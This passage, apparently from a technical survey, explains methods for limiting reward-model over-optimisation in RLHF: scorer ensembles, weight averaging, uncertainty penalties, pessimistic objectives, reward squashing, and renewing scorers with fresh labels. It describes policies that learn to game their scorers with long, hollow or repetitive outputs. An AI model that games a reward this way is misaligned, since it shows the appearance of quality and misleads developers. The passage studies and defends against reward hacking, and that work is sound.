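Stopping training early can work as well as any other method if the developer knows when to stop. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.5% against the starting policy at its best checkpoint, but fell to 0.1% by the end of one pass over the prompts. They found the best checkpoint by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare outputs on up to 256 test prompts at each of ten points in training. With human judges, this could have taken 2,560 comparisons, more than many small projects have in total.

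### Combining several scorers

An ensemble can lower the reward for particular outputs, whereas a KL penalty treats good and bad changes to the policy alike. Suppose k scorers give an output the scores r₁ to rₖ. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to turn them into one reward:

- mean: (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ
- mean minus variance: mean − λ × average of (rᵢ − mean)²

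Here λ sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies the rules to three invented outputs, with λ at 0.5.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.5, 1.0, 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.92 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

B has a higher mean than A because its two high scores outweigh its low one. A ranks higher under the other two rules, but with λ below about 0.43, B would also rank higher under the mean-minus-variance rule.

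The minimum and the variance also require the scorers to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry model does not set. If the second scorer gave every answer to this prompt 2 extra points, its preferences would not change. But A's scores would become 2.0, 4.1 and 1.9, B's would become 3.5, 3.0 and 3.0, and both cautious rules would now pick B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a scorer's uncertainty, calls centring the scores a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Its ensembles are trained with a penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A developer can also choose one reference answer and subtract each scorer's score for it from that scorer's other scores.

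Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' synthetic design and used a 7-billion-parameter scorer, instead of people, to label a pair of answers to each of 46,000 prompts. They trained the five scorers in an ensemble on the same labels, but in different orders and with different random starting weights in the final layer. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

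With scorers of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single scorer by about 30% when the labels were exact and by up to about 75% when they were noisy (the figure in the paper's abstract is 70%). The minimum and mean-minus-variance rules did not lead to over-optimisation in either case, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

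Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward, whereas a single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as large. An ensemble may therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its performance declines.

Changes in the scorers' disagreement during training help explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the scorers grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when it maximised the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards outputs that some scorers overrated.

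Four scorers worked noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. The advantage persisted when the researchers trained on less data and when they used scorers nearly as large as the policy. But the judge was always a model, and the main experiments used 46,000 labels.

### Errors that all the scorers share

Output C in the table passes every rule. Suppose it is a long answer with little content, and all three scorers learned from the same labels that longer answers are better. Their scores are high and nearly equal, so no way of combining them can reveal the error.

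*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of scorers both in reinforcement learning and in selecting among finished outputs. The ensembles did better than single scorers, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the scorers made similar errors. Ensembles built from separately pretrained language models generalised better than ensembles whose scorers differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. Few developers can afford to pretrain several language models, but they could build scorers from different public ones.

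A simple model shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Let each scorer's error be a shared part S plus an independent part E. The mean of k scorers then has an error variance of

Var(S) + Var(E)/k

while the disagreement among them reflects only Var(E). If the two parts are equal in size, five scorers reduce the error variance by 40%, and even a thousand cannot halve it. The disagreement says nothing about the half that remains.

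Scarce labels probably increase the error that the scorers share. If a bad kind of output appears in one comparison and wins it by chance, every scorer trained on the full dataset learns from that win. Training each scorer on its own random sample, drawn with replacement, would help expose the error. Any one comparison is missing from about 37% of such samples, so there is only a 10% chance that all five scorers would be trained on the misleading label. But each scorer would then train on only about 63% of the distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every scorer all the data because training on less produces worse scorers.

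Taking the minimum score across several scorers can also be too cautious, because one scorer's mistaken low score is enough to suppress a good output. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) therefore proposes an objective that balances performance against robustness, using a Bayesian ensemble to represent the range of plausible rewards.

### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Five full scorers take five times the memory and computation of one. A developer can save most of this by giving one language model several final layers, or several sets of low-rank adaptation weights. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), the low-rank ensembles were more effective against reward hacking in a comparison of the two. They still have to score every output several times.

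Weight averaging, known as WARM, reduces the cost during policy training to that of a single scorer. The developer trains several scorers from the same starting model, averages each weight across them and keeps only the result. If the scorers differ only in their final layers, this is exactly the mean rule, because

((u₁ + … + uₖ)/k) · h = (u₁ · h + … + uₖ · h)/k

When the whole network varies, the two differ. In either case, the developer can no longer see where the scorers disagree, and so has no sign of which outputs are uncertain.

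Fu and colleagues tested the method with five scorers trained with different random seeds and learning rates. After one pass over the prompts, the policy had a length-controlled win rate of 60.7% against the starting policy, compared with 0.1% for ordinary PPO. When they trained for a second pass, the averaged scorer was no longer effective.

### Measuring uncertainty with one scorer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), estimate uncertainty from one scorer by checking how well the labelled data cover an output's hidden representation h. Their measure is

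U(x, y) = b √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h), where M = λI + sum of hhᵀ over all labelled outputs

The matrix M measures how much the labelled outputs vary in each direction of the representation. I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the scale. U is small for an output that resembles many labelled ones and large for one whose representation points in a direction the labelled outputs rarely covered. A developer can compute M⁻¹ once, before policy training begins.

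In the earlier example of 500 pairs, the accurate answer was also the longer one 99% of the time. This measure could catch an error there that an ensemble misses. Suppose the representation has just two numbers, one for accuracy and one for length, each either +1 or −1. Of the 1,000 labelled outputs, 990 are either accurate and long or inaccurate and short, and only ten are accurate and short or inaccurate and long. With λ and b at 1, U is 0.03 for a long accurate answer and 0.31, nearly ten times as high, for a long inaccurate one. Five scorers could all have learned to reward length and so agree on the long inaccurate answer, but its high U would still show that it is uncertain. This works only if the representation encodes accuracy and length separately, and the representation of a scorer that has learned to rely on length may no longer do so.

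Another weakness of M is that it counts outputs, not comparisons. If both answers in every labelled pair contain bullet points, bullet points count as familiar under M, although no label shows whether people like them. The Bayesian scorer in *RewardUQ* uses a similar formula but builds the matrix from the difference between the two representations in each pair. A feature that both answers always share then contributes nothing, so the scorer's uncertainty about it remains.

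To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies and scorers, with a 13-billion-parameter gold scorer. During PPO, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. U correlated positively with this gap, much as an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter scorers did. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter scorers, roughly the same total size as the single scorer, tracked the gap much less well, and on Reddit summaries its correlation was negative.

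They then used the measure in training. Subtracting U from each output's score is the obvious way, but it assumes the worst about every output separately. It could treat length as overrated in one answer and underrated in another, although a single scorer can't make both errors at once. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the one set of final-layer weights, within the range the data allow, that is worst for the policy as a whole. It maximises

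average score of the policy − average score of reference answers − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β × KL

where g is the average representation of the policy's outputs minus that of the reference answers. The researchers prove that this is less cautious than a separate penalty on every output.

The next comparison used scorers trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 together with human labelling to judge the policies. The table shows how often AdvPO's answer won and lost; the rest were ties.

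| Opponent | HH-RLHF: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| PPO with the reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter scorers | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |
| Three 7-billion-parameter scorers | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60.0% / 33.0% |
| Five low-rank scorers | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84.0% / 16.0% |

AdvPO outperformed every method it was compared with, but its uncertainty measure does not explain all of that advantage. On summarization, AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, and the lead fell to 16 when PPO also used the reference answers, which were good summaries. On HH-RLHF, where the reference answers varied in quality, all but one of AdvPO's leads were much smaller.

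### Which uncertainty estimates are well calibrated

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if the scorer is wrong more often when the estimate is high. *RewardUQ* compares four methods by this standard: ensembles of small networks on a frozen model, ensembles of low-rank adaptations, a DPO model with parts switched off at random, and a Bayesian final layer. The scorers were trained on about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

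All four were about equally well calibrated. For the two model sizes examined in detail, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The four were similar partly because the researchers discarded poorly calibrated settings before choosing the best of the rest. Their check on the upper and lower bounds also penalises only ranges that are too narrow, so a scorer that gave every preference a range from 0% to 100% would pass it perfectly. They therefore used a separate ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

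On that ranking, the Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a scorer. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than methods that adapt the whole network. This favours starting from an existing scorer when there are too few labels to retrain a large model.

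*RewardUQ* measured calibration on RewardBench answers and did not train policies. The estimates it tested could be much less reliable for the unusual outputs that a policy produces when it is trained to get high scores. Another reason for caution is that Wen and colleagues found that calibration barely predicted the results of policy training.

### How large the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues chose λ, the price of disagreement, by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They treat the reward of an output as a random quantity with distribution p, such as the spread of scores in an ensemble. An imagined adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β × KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The adversary's best choice is to weight each possible reward r by exp(−r/β), which gives the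 output an effective reward of

−β log(average of exp(−r/β) over p)

If β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

When the uncertainty is normally distributed, the right rule is therefore the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ equal to 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy, so λ needs no separate tuning, but they note that the two β values can differ.

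The formula can give a very large penalty. With β at 0.01, λ would be 50, but Coste and colleagues report a PPO run with the same β and λ at only 0.1. For output B from the earlier table, with β at 0.1, the exact formula gives an effective reward of 1.11, just above the output's lowest score. The normal approximation gives −6.25 (with the variance estimated in the usual way for small samples), far below any of the three scorers' scores. Hahami and colleagues note that the approximation penalizes too heavily at small β, but they still recommend it for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores.

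The variance is also hard to estimate. With five scorers and normal errors, the estimate has a relative error of √(2/(5 − 1)), or 71%, and reducing that to 20% would take 51 scorers. A developer who uses an ensemble should therefore test several values of λ rather than rely on the theoretical one. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments.

The derivation also shows that uncertainty alone isn't a reason to lower the reward. In a Bayesian version without an adversary, the sign of the variance term reverses, and normally distributed uncertainty raises the effective reward to μ + σ²/(2β), since an uncertain output might be excellent. The reason to lower it is that training searches for outputs the scorer overrates, which makes a high score on an unfamiliar output more suspect than the same score on a random one.

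### What pessimism can guarantee

Suppose a developer could compute, for every output, a range that is sure to contain its true reward. Output A has appeared in hundreds of comparisons and has a range of 0.9 to 1.1. Output D won its only comparison and has a range of −1 to 7. A scorer fitted by maximum likelihood gives a single best estimate for each, perhaps 1 and 3, so a policy trained on it chooses D and could get a true reward as low as −1. A pessimistic policy compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.9 and −1, and chooses A.

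In general, the chosen output's true reward is below the best output's by at most the width of the best output's range, however wide the ranges of the other outputs are. The chosen output's true reward is at least the bottom of its own range. That bottom is at least as high as the bottom of the best output's range, because otherwise the policy would have chosen the best output. The bottom of the best output's range is below its true reward by at most the width of that range.

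With pessimism, the labels need to cover only the outputs of some good policy, a condition called *partial coverage*. Maximum likelihood needs much broader coverage, because its loss depends on the uncertainty about whichever outputs it chooses. The difference is large when labels are few, because good answers to a prompt usually vary less than bad ones. But if the labels cover no good outputs, pessimism can only keep the policy among mediocre ones.

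Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), prove a guarantee of this kind for general scorers. For each candidate policy, their algorithm finds the scorer that minimises

η × (expected reward of the policy − expected reward of a baseline) + loss on the labels

and then chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest, after a KL penalty. The scorer may rate the policy as low as it likes, but it has to keep explaining the labels. The baseline is there because labels reveal only differences in reward. Compared with any policy that the data cover, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

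At that rate, quadrupling the number of labels would halve the bound, but the bound is too loose to show whether 1,000 labels are enough. It contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. For R = 5, the factor is about 22,000, and with 1,000 labels the bound on the shortfall would be much greater than 5, although the shortfall cannot exceed 5.

The algorithm has a simple practical form. Under certain conditions on the set of possible scorers, Liu, Lu and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding an imitation term to DPO:

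DPO loss − ηβ × average log π(y|x) over answers from the baseline

In the experiments, the baseline consists of the preferred answers in the dataset, so the imitation term counters DPO's tendency to shift probability to answers that nobody compared. The term changes the direction of each example's contribution to training, which strengthening DPO's KL constraint does not do, since that changes only the contribution's size.

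RPO was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and the other on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. In both cases, the preferred answers kept a higher probability than under DPO, but the gains in quality were smaller. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time with the larger dataset and 54% with the smaller, on 150 prompts each, with a margin of error of about 8 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% with the larger dataset, but only from 15.4% to 15.5% with the smaller one. RPO adds little computation to DPO, but it helped less in the experiment with fewer labels.

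*Reward distillation* limits DPO in another way. For each pair, the developer minimises the squared difference between the gap in the policy's implicit rewards and the gap in the scorer's scores, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap, as with IPO. With several scorers, the developer can use the one that rates the policy lowest, which makes the method pessimistic. But if all the scorers overrate long answers, the policy will learn to overrate them too.

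### Squashing the scores

A developer can also leave the scorer's ranking alone and reduce the reward for extreme scores. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the score r(x, y) with

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where y_ref is a reference answer to the same prompt and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The new reward is the probability, according to the scorer, that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. Raising the score from level with the reference to 1 point above it increases the reward by 0.23. Raising it from 5 points above to 6 increases the reward by only 0.004.

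Squashing each score's margin over the reference with a sigmoid changes which behaviour training favours. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1.5 points above the reference, while another scores 10 points above it a fifth of the time and level with it otherwise. The average raw margins are 1.5 and 2.0, so training on raw scores favours the second. After squashing, the averages are 0.82 and 0.60, so training favours the first. Squashing doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank, so best-of-n would still pick the 10-point answer.

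A bounded reward also makes the effect of the KL penalty more predictable. If the squashed reward starts at 0.5 on average, training can raise it by at most 0.5. Any policy that beats the starting policy on the penalised objective must then be within 0.5/β nats of it in KL divergence, which is 5 nats for β = 0.1. Raw scores give no such limit, because a high enough score can offset any KL penalty.

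Fu and colleagues trained their scorer on about 33,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and compared PAR with several other methods. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
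| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Score from averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

No method improved much on the best checkpoint of ordinary PPO. PAR's advantage is that it kept the policy good for longer, which gives the developer more time to notice a problem. It also kept the policy good through a second pass, while rescaling and weight averaging did not. Clipping probably failed because the running mean and the ceiling rose along with the policy's scores.

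PAR worked about as well with one reference answer per prompt as with ten. Without a reference it did much worse, as expected when the raw scores have no fixed zero. Across the shaping methods, the scorer's predicted preference matched the judge's win rate until the prediction reached about 0.8, after which the win rate fell. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference, which could serve as a provisional warning level in similar runs.

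Squashing may help mostly by stabilising PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made these predictions less accurate. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with unbounded scores. The near-total collapse of ordinary PPO in their experiments may therefore have been due as much to unstable training as to scorer errors. Squashing is easy to try with either algorithm, but it will probably help less with GRPO.

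### Choosing among the methods

These methods can be combined because they act on different parts of training. For a small project using PPO, a squashed score with one reference answer and a modest KL penalty is a sensible starting point, since both add almost no compute. A single-scorer uncertainty estimate comes next, and a full ensemble makes sense mainly if the scorers are small or come from different base models. For DPO, the imitation term adds the least compute. This advice is extrapolation for a project with 1,000 labels, because the smallest dataset size given in the table below is several times larger.

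| Method | Extra cost | Error it limits | Labels in the main tests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Little for the penalty; repeated quality checks for stopping | Any error that grows as the policy moves away | About 47,000 in Stiennon and colleagues' human test | People, and gold models |
| Ensemble with minimum or variance penalty | Training and running about five scorers | Errors on which the scorers differ | 46,000, with some smaller sets | Gold model |
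| Weight averaging | Training several scorers, running one | Random differences between scorers | About 33,000 | Language model |
| AdvPO | One matrix and some reference answers | Overrated outputs unlike the labelled ones | Two large public datasets | GPT-4 with human labelling |
| RPO | One extra term in the DPO loss | Probability moving to outputs nobody compared | About 7,000 pairs, and a set with 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 |
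| PAR | One reference score per prompt | Pursuit of extreme scores; unstable PPO | About 33,000 | Language model |

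## Monitoring the run and renewing the scorer with fresh labels

Penalties and pessimism can limit how far the policy exploits the scorer's errors, but correcting those errors takes new labels. In their work on D2PO, a method that renews the scorer during training, Singhal and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed scorer goes out of date. They trained scorers on 50,000 gold labels, trained policies on those scorers' pseudo-labels, and checked during training how often each scorer correctly ranked two fresh outputs from the current policy. On most tasks, accuracy fell as training went on. It fell most clearly on the Word Collector and Math tasks, and at some points accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

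Having many labels at the start did not prevent this. With the same total number of gold labels, methods that used them all before training ended with much lower gold rewards than methods that used some during training. A developer with few labels therefore has good reason to save some for use during training, even though the first scorer will be weaker.

### How D2PO works

D2PO alternates between many cheap pseudo-labels and a few gold labels:

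1. Train a scorer on 1,600 gold labels, and train the policy on the same labels with DPO.
2. Have the policy write two outputs to a prompt. The scorer marks the better one, and DPO updates the policy on that pseudo-label. The pair also goes into a pool.
3. After a set number of such pairs, choose a few from the pool and obtain gold labels for them. The default choice is the pairs with the smallest gap between the two scores.
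4. Update the scorer on these gold labels, and update the policy on them too.
5. Empty the pool and return to step 2.

The scorer trains only on gold labels. Its wrong pseudo-labels can harm the policy, but unlike a scorer that learns from its own labels, this scorer never trains on them.

The main tests used four artificial tasks whose true reward is known. Word Collector counts how many of 30 common words appear in a 50-word answer, and Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in a short text. Contrastive Distillation rewards text that a larger language model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely. Math penalises each departure from the single correct way of working out an expression.

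| Task | Gold labels before training | Gold labels during training | Gold labels per round | Pseudo-labels per round | Pseudo-labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 1,600 | 1,000 | 4 | 64 | 16,000 |
| Word Collector | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2 | 32 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 1,600 | 2,000 | 5 | 160 | 64,000 |
| Math | 1,600 | 2,000 | 10 | 160 | 32,000 |

The rounds are very small, so the scorer never falls far behind the policy. Its accuracy on the policy's current outputs stayed above chance and improved during training. The scorer was also often more accurate than the policy's implicit reward at the same stage.

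### What the extra pseudo-labels added

D2PO's closest competitor, a gold-only method, trained the policy on the same fresh gold labels but had no scorer. D2PO reached higher rewards on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation and reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns, but it showed no clear gain on Math. Singhal and colleagues report that on Word Collector, D2PO needed 100 gold labels to reach a reward that took the gold-only method 300. They give that reward as about 35, which is above the task's maximum of 30, so the comparison may come from Unique Nouns. In either case, the threefold saving was seen on only one artificial task.

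D2PO also made many more policy updates than the gold-only method, which could have explained its advantage. To check, the researchers ran the gold-only method over each batch of labels several times. With 4,000 gold labels on Word Collector, its reward rose from 12.1 with one pass to 16.2 with four, then fell to 12.3 with eight and 2.1 with sixteen, which gave as many training pairs as D2PO used. Mixing in older gold labels did no better than four passes. The scorer seems to help by supplying labels for new text.

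A smaller experiment tested how many labels a renewal needs. The researchers updated a scorer on 5 or 50 labelled pairs of outputs from the first sixteenth of a D2PO run, then tested it on 250 other pairs from the same stage. Five labels raised accuracy from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns. Fifty labels gave no further gain. On Word Collector, 50 labels raised accuracy from 60% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. When a DPO model was used as the scorer, its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tasks. A handful of labels may be enough to correct a scorer that prefers the worse output more often than not, but the updated scorers were still wrong on about 40% of pairs.

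When the policy acted as its own scorer, training was unstable. It failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math and did poorly on Word Collector. It did best of all on Contrastive Distillation, but training failed there too when gold labels made up a smaller share. Singhal and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels make a policy a worse judge when the same weights are used to both write and judge. A separate DPO model, trained only on gold labels and used only for judging, did about as well as an ordinary scorer, which supports that explanation. *URPO* is another method in which a model supplies its own reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), its self-generated rewards also often failed to produce a reliable internal judge without human preference data.

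The policies for the artificial tasks had only 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for Math. For ordinary chat, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies with either 500 fresh labels from GPT-4, which cost $60, or 3,000 from a public scorer called Eurus. D2PO raised the gold reward more than its competitors did within these budgets. However, the renewed scorer beat a fixed one in accuracy by less than it had on the artificial tasks, and AlpacaEval 2.0 results showed no consistent pattern. The researchers note that their gold rewards need not agree with that benchmark. The benefit for real users therefore remains uncertain.

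### Renewing the scorer over several rounds

Few projects can get labels from people two at a time on demand, so larger, less frequent batches are more practical. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of such batches. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled pairs of outputs for 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new proxy scorer and ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy with almost no KL penalty.

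In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance. Some of the improvement comes from having more labels. But the reward also improved when each new scorer was trained on only the latest 1,000 labels, so labels on the newer policy's outputs must have helped too. Training each scorer on all the labels so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the scorers' outputs or weights across rounds did not improve on using the latest scorer. There is no reason to discard old labels in a small project, where refitting a scorer takes little compute.

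Gains from renewing the scorer flattened after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every variant. Policies that had already over-optimised were also hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the scorers had improved. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable method. Moving the policy's weights partway back towards the original gave steady improvement on average but could not repair the worst runs.

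D2PO works without ever restarting its policy, probably because it renews the scorer after at most 160 pseudo-labels on the artificial tasks, while Wolf and colleagues' policies trained for thousands of steps on an outdated scorer. Continuing with the same policy should be safe if a developer can catch the problem early, but if fresh labels arrive only after the outputs have visibly deteriorated, restarting the policy with the new scorer makes better use of them.

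Restarting training with a new policy carries a risk, because a scorer corrected on one policy's behavior may be wrong about another's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by McKinney and colleagues that rewards learned during a run can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's repaired rewards still worked after a restart in simulated control tasks, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than during the repair. This suggests training the new policy for about as many steps as the old one.

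### Continual updates and their instability

Asghari and colleagues updated the scorer and the policy after every 64 labels. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but cost performance. Their remedy was a small change to the training signal. If p is the scorer's probability that output y beats output y′, the usual signal for raising the probability of y is p − ½, and they used

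p − ½ + ε

with ε a small positive number. Suppose p is 0.7. Training uses the pair in both orders, so without ε the better output gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With ε at 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Both outputs gain relative to text that the policy did not write. This may counter the drift towards uncompared outputs that affects DPO, though the explanation is an inference from the formula. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly on fresh labels without a scorer, and could not make it competitive. That agrees with D2PO at a much larger scale, since their policy had 9 billion parameters. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for people in both training and evaluation.

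In reasoning tasks with reference answers, *Cooper* (2025) also found that updating the scorer during training counters reward hacking. Open-ended tasks are harder. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on clinical counselling and story writing, and found that retraining the scorer on the bad habits they had discovered did not prevent further hacking. One possible reason, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is that the policy and the scorer may adapt to each other until they settle on a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

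Baldo and colleagues got better results by adding penalties while training continued. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 outputs with their scores and looked for undesirable habits that the scorer seemed to reward. If it found one in at least two groups of outputs, it wrote a description, and a smaller model then checked every output against the current list. The reward became

score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the output

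and a habit left the list when sampled outputs no longer showed it. On a counselling benchmark, the policy trained on the scorer alone peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the one with penalties peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The stories improved similarly, from a final 54.8 to 60.5. The method needs no new preference labels, but it can penalise only what the language model recognises as a fault.

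### Which pairs to label

Singhal and colleagues generally found that random pairs worked about as well as pairs with the smallest score gap, and on Contrastive Distillation random pairs worked better. A small gap is a poor guide to how informative a label will be because it can occur whether the scorers agree or disagree. If every scorer in an ensemble gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the answers are probably about equally good, and the label will be close to random. If half the scorers instead give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label will help show which group is right. The expected information about the scorers is zero in the first case and 0.37 nats in the second.

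Even a good uncertainty estimate misses mistakes that the scorers make with high confidence. If a scorer rates outputs with some empty flourish 3 points too high, then in many pairs where only one output has the flourish, it will predict with 95% confidence that this output is better. The smallest-gap rule will never select those pairs, but random sampling will. If 10% of outputs have the flourish, about 9 of 50 random pairs will contain exactly one such output.

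*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on a larger scale. For each prompt, a rule chose two answers from a pool written by 30 language models, and another model labelled them. The researchers then used the pairs to train a scorer and, separately, a model with DPO. The table gives each model's improvement over its starting point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

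| Rule | Pairs it chooses | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Scorer, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two answers likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One likely best, one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

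The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the scorer as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparisons made no measurable difference to the scorer, as in D2PO, and made the policy worse. Looking for the best answers also did harm, because it produced pairs of similarly good answers.

Pairs with large gaps worked much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for scorers, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a scorer trained on the full set without active selection. These results come from a pool of answers by both strong and weak models, and one policy's outputs differ less from each other. Training on the most extreme pairs from a single policy can even hurt, as Xiao and colleagues found when they paired the best and worst of 400 samples.

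*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active choice on the policy's own fresh outputs, which is closer to renewing a scorer during a run. The selection rule picked the prompts where the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. Across policies of up to 7 billion parameters, it gave no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active choice did make one fragile model, Gemma-2B, more stable. With a safety scorer as judge, that model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random choice, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, and lost nothing under active choice. The study tested only one selection rule and had no separate scorer for the labels to improve.

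These findings conflict less with Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving than they seem to. That saving comes from a whole method that continually renews the scorer, stabilises the update and models the scorer's uncertainty, so choosing better pairs accounts for only part of it. Active choice also has theoretical support. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a selection rule with a guarantee on the number of labels that a particular problem needs, and a simpler rule based on uncertainty.

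If a few hundred labels are available during a run, the largest share should go to random pairs of current outputs. These improve the scorer about as much as uncertain pairs do, and unlike hand-picked pairs, they give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. Some of the remaining labels should go to top-scoring outputs, where confident mistakes do the most damage. Pairs on which several scorers disagree could go to a stronger language model instead of a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses such a judge during reinforcement learning, but it uses the verdicts to train the policy directly and leaves retraining the scorer as an extension.

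### Warning signs

The most direct warning is a widening gap between the improvement the scorer predicts and the improvement people see. Suppose a developer compares the current policy with an earlier version on 100 prompts. Averaging σ(score difference) over the pairs gives the scorer's predicted win rate for the current policy. If the prediction is 72% and people choose the current policy 52% of the time, the 20-point gap is well outside the ±10-point margin of error. The scorer is overstating the gain, even though quality has not yet begun to fall. A gap already present at the first check may only mean that the scorer's probabilities are too extreme.

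People who compare one pair at a time can miss repetition across outputs. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the policy trained on the scorer alone. By the end of story training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Someone reading a single story would have no reason to mark it down for that word. Counting the most common openings and unusual words across a few hundred outputs would reveal the repetition without any labels.

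The other signs are just as partial.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while fresh human comparisons stall | Exploitation of any error that people notice | Faults that people like or overlook; small declines, when comparisons are few |
| Accuracy on random fresh pairs falls | A scorer that is out of date | A rare but heavily rewarded error |
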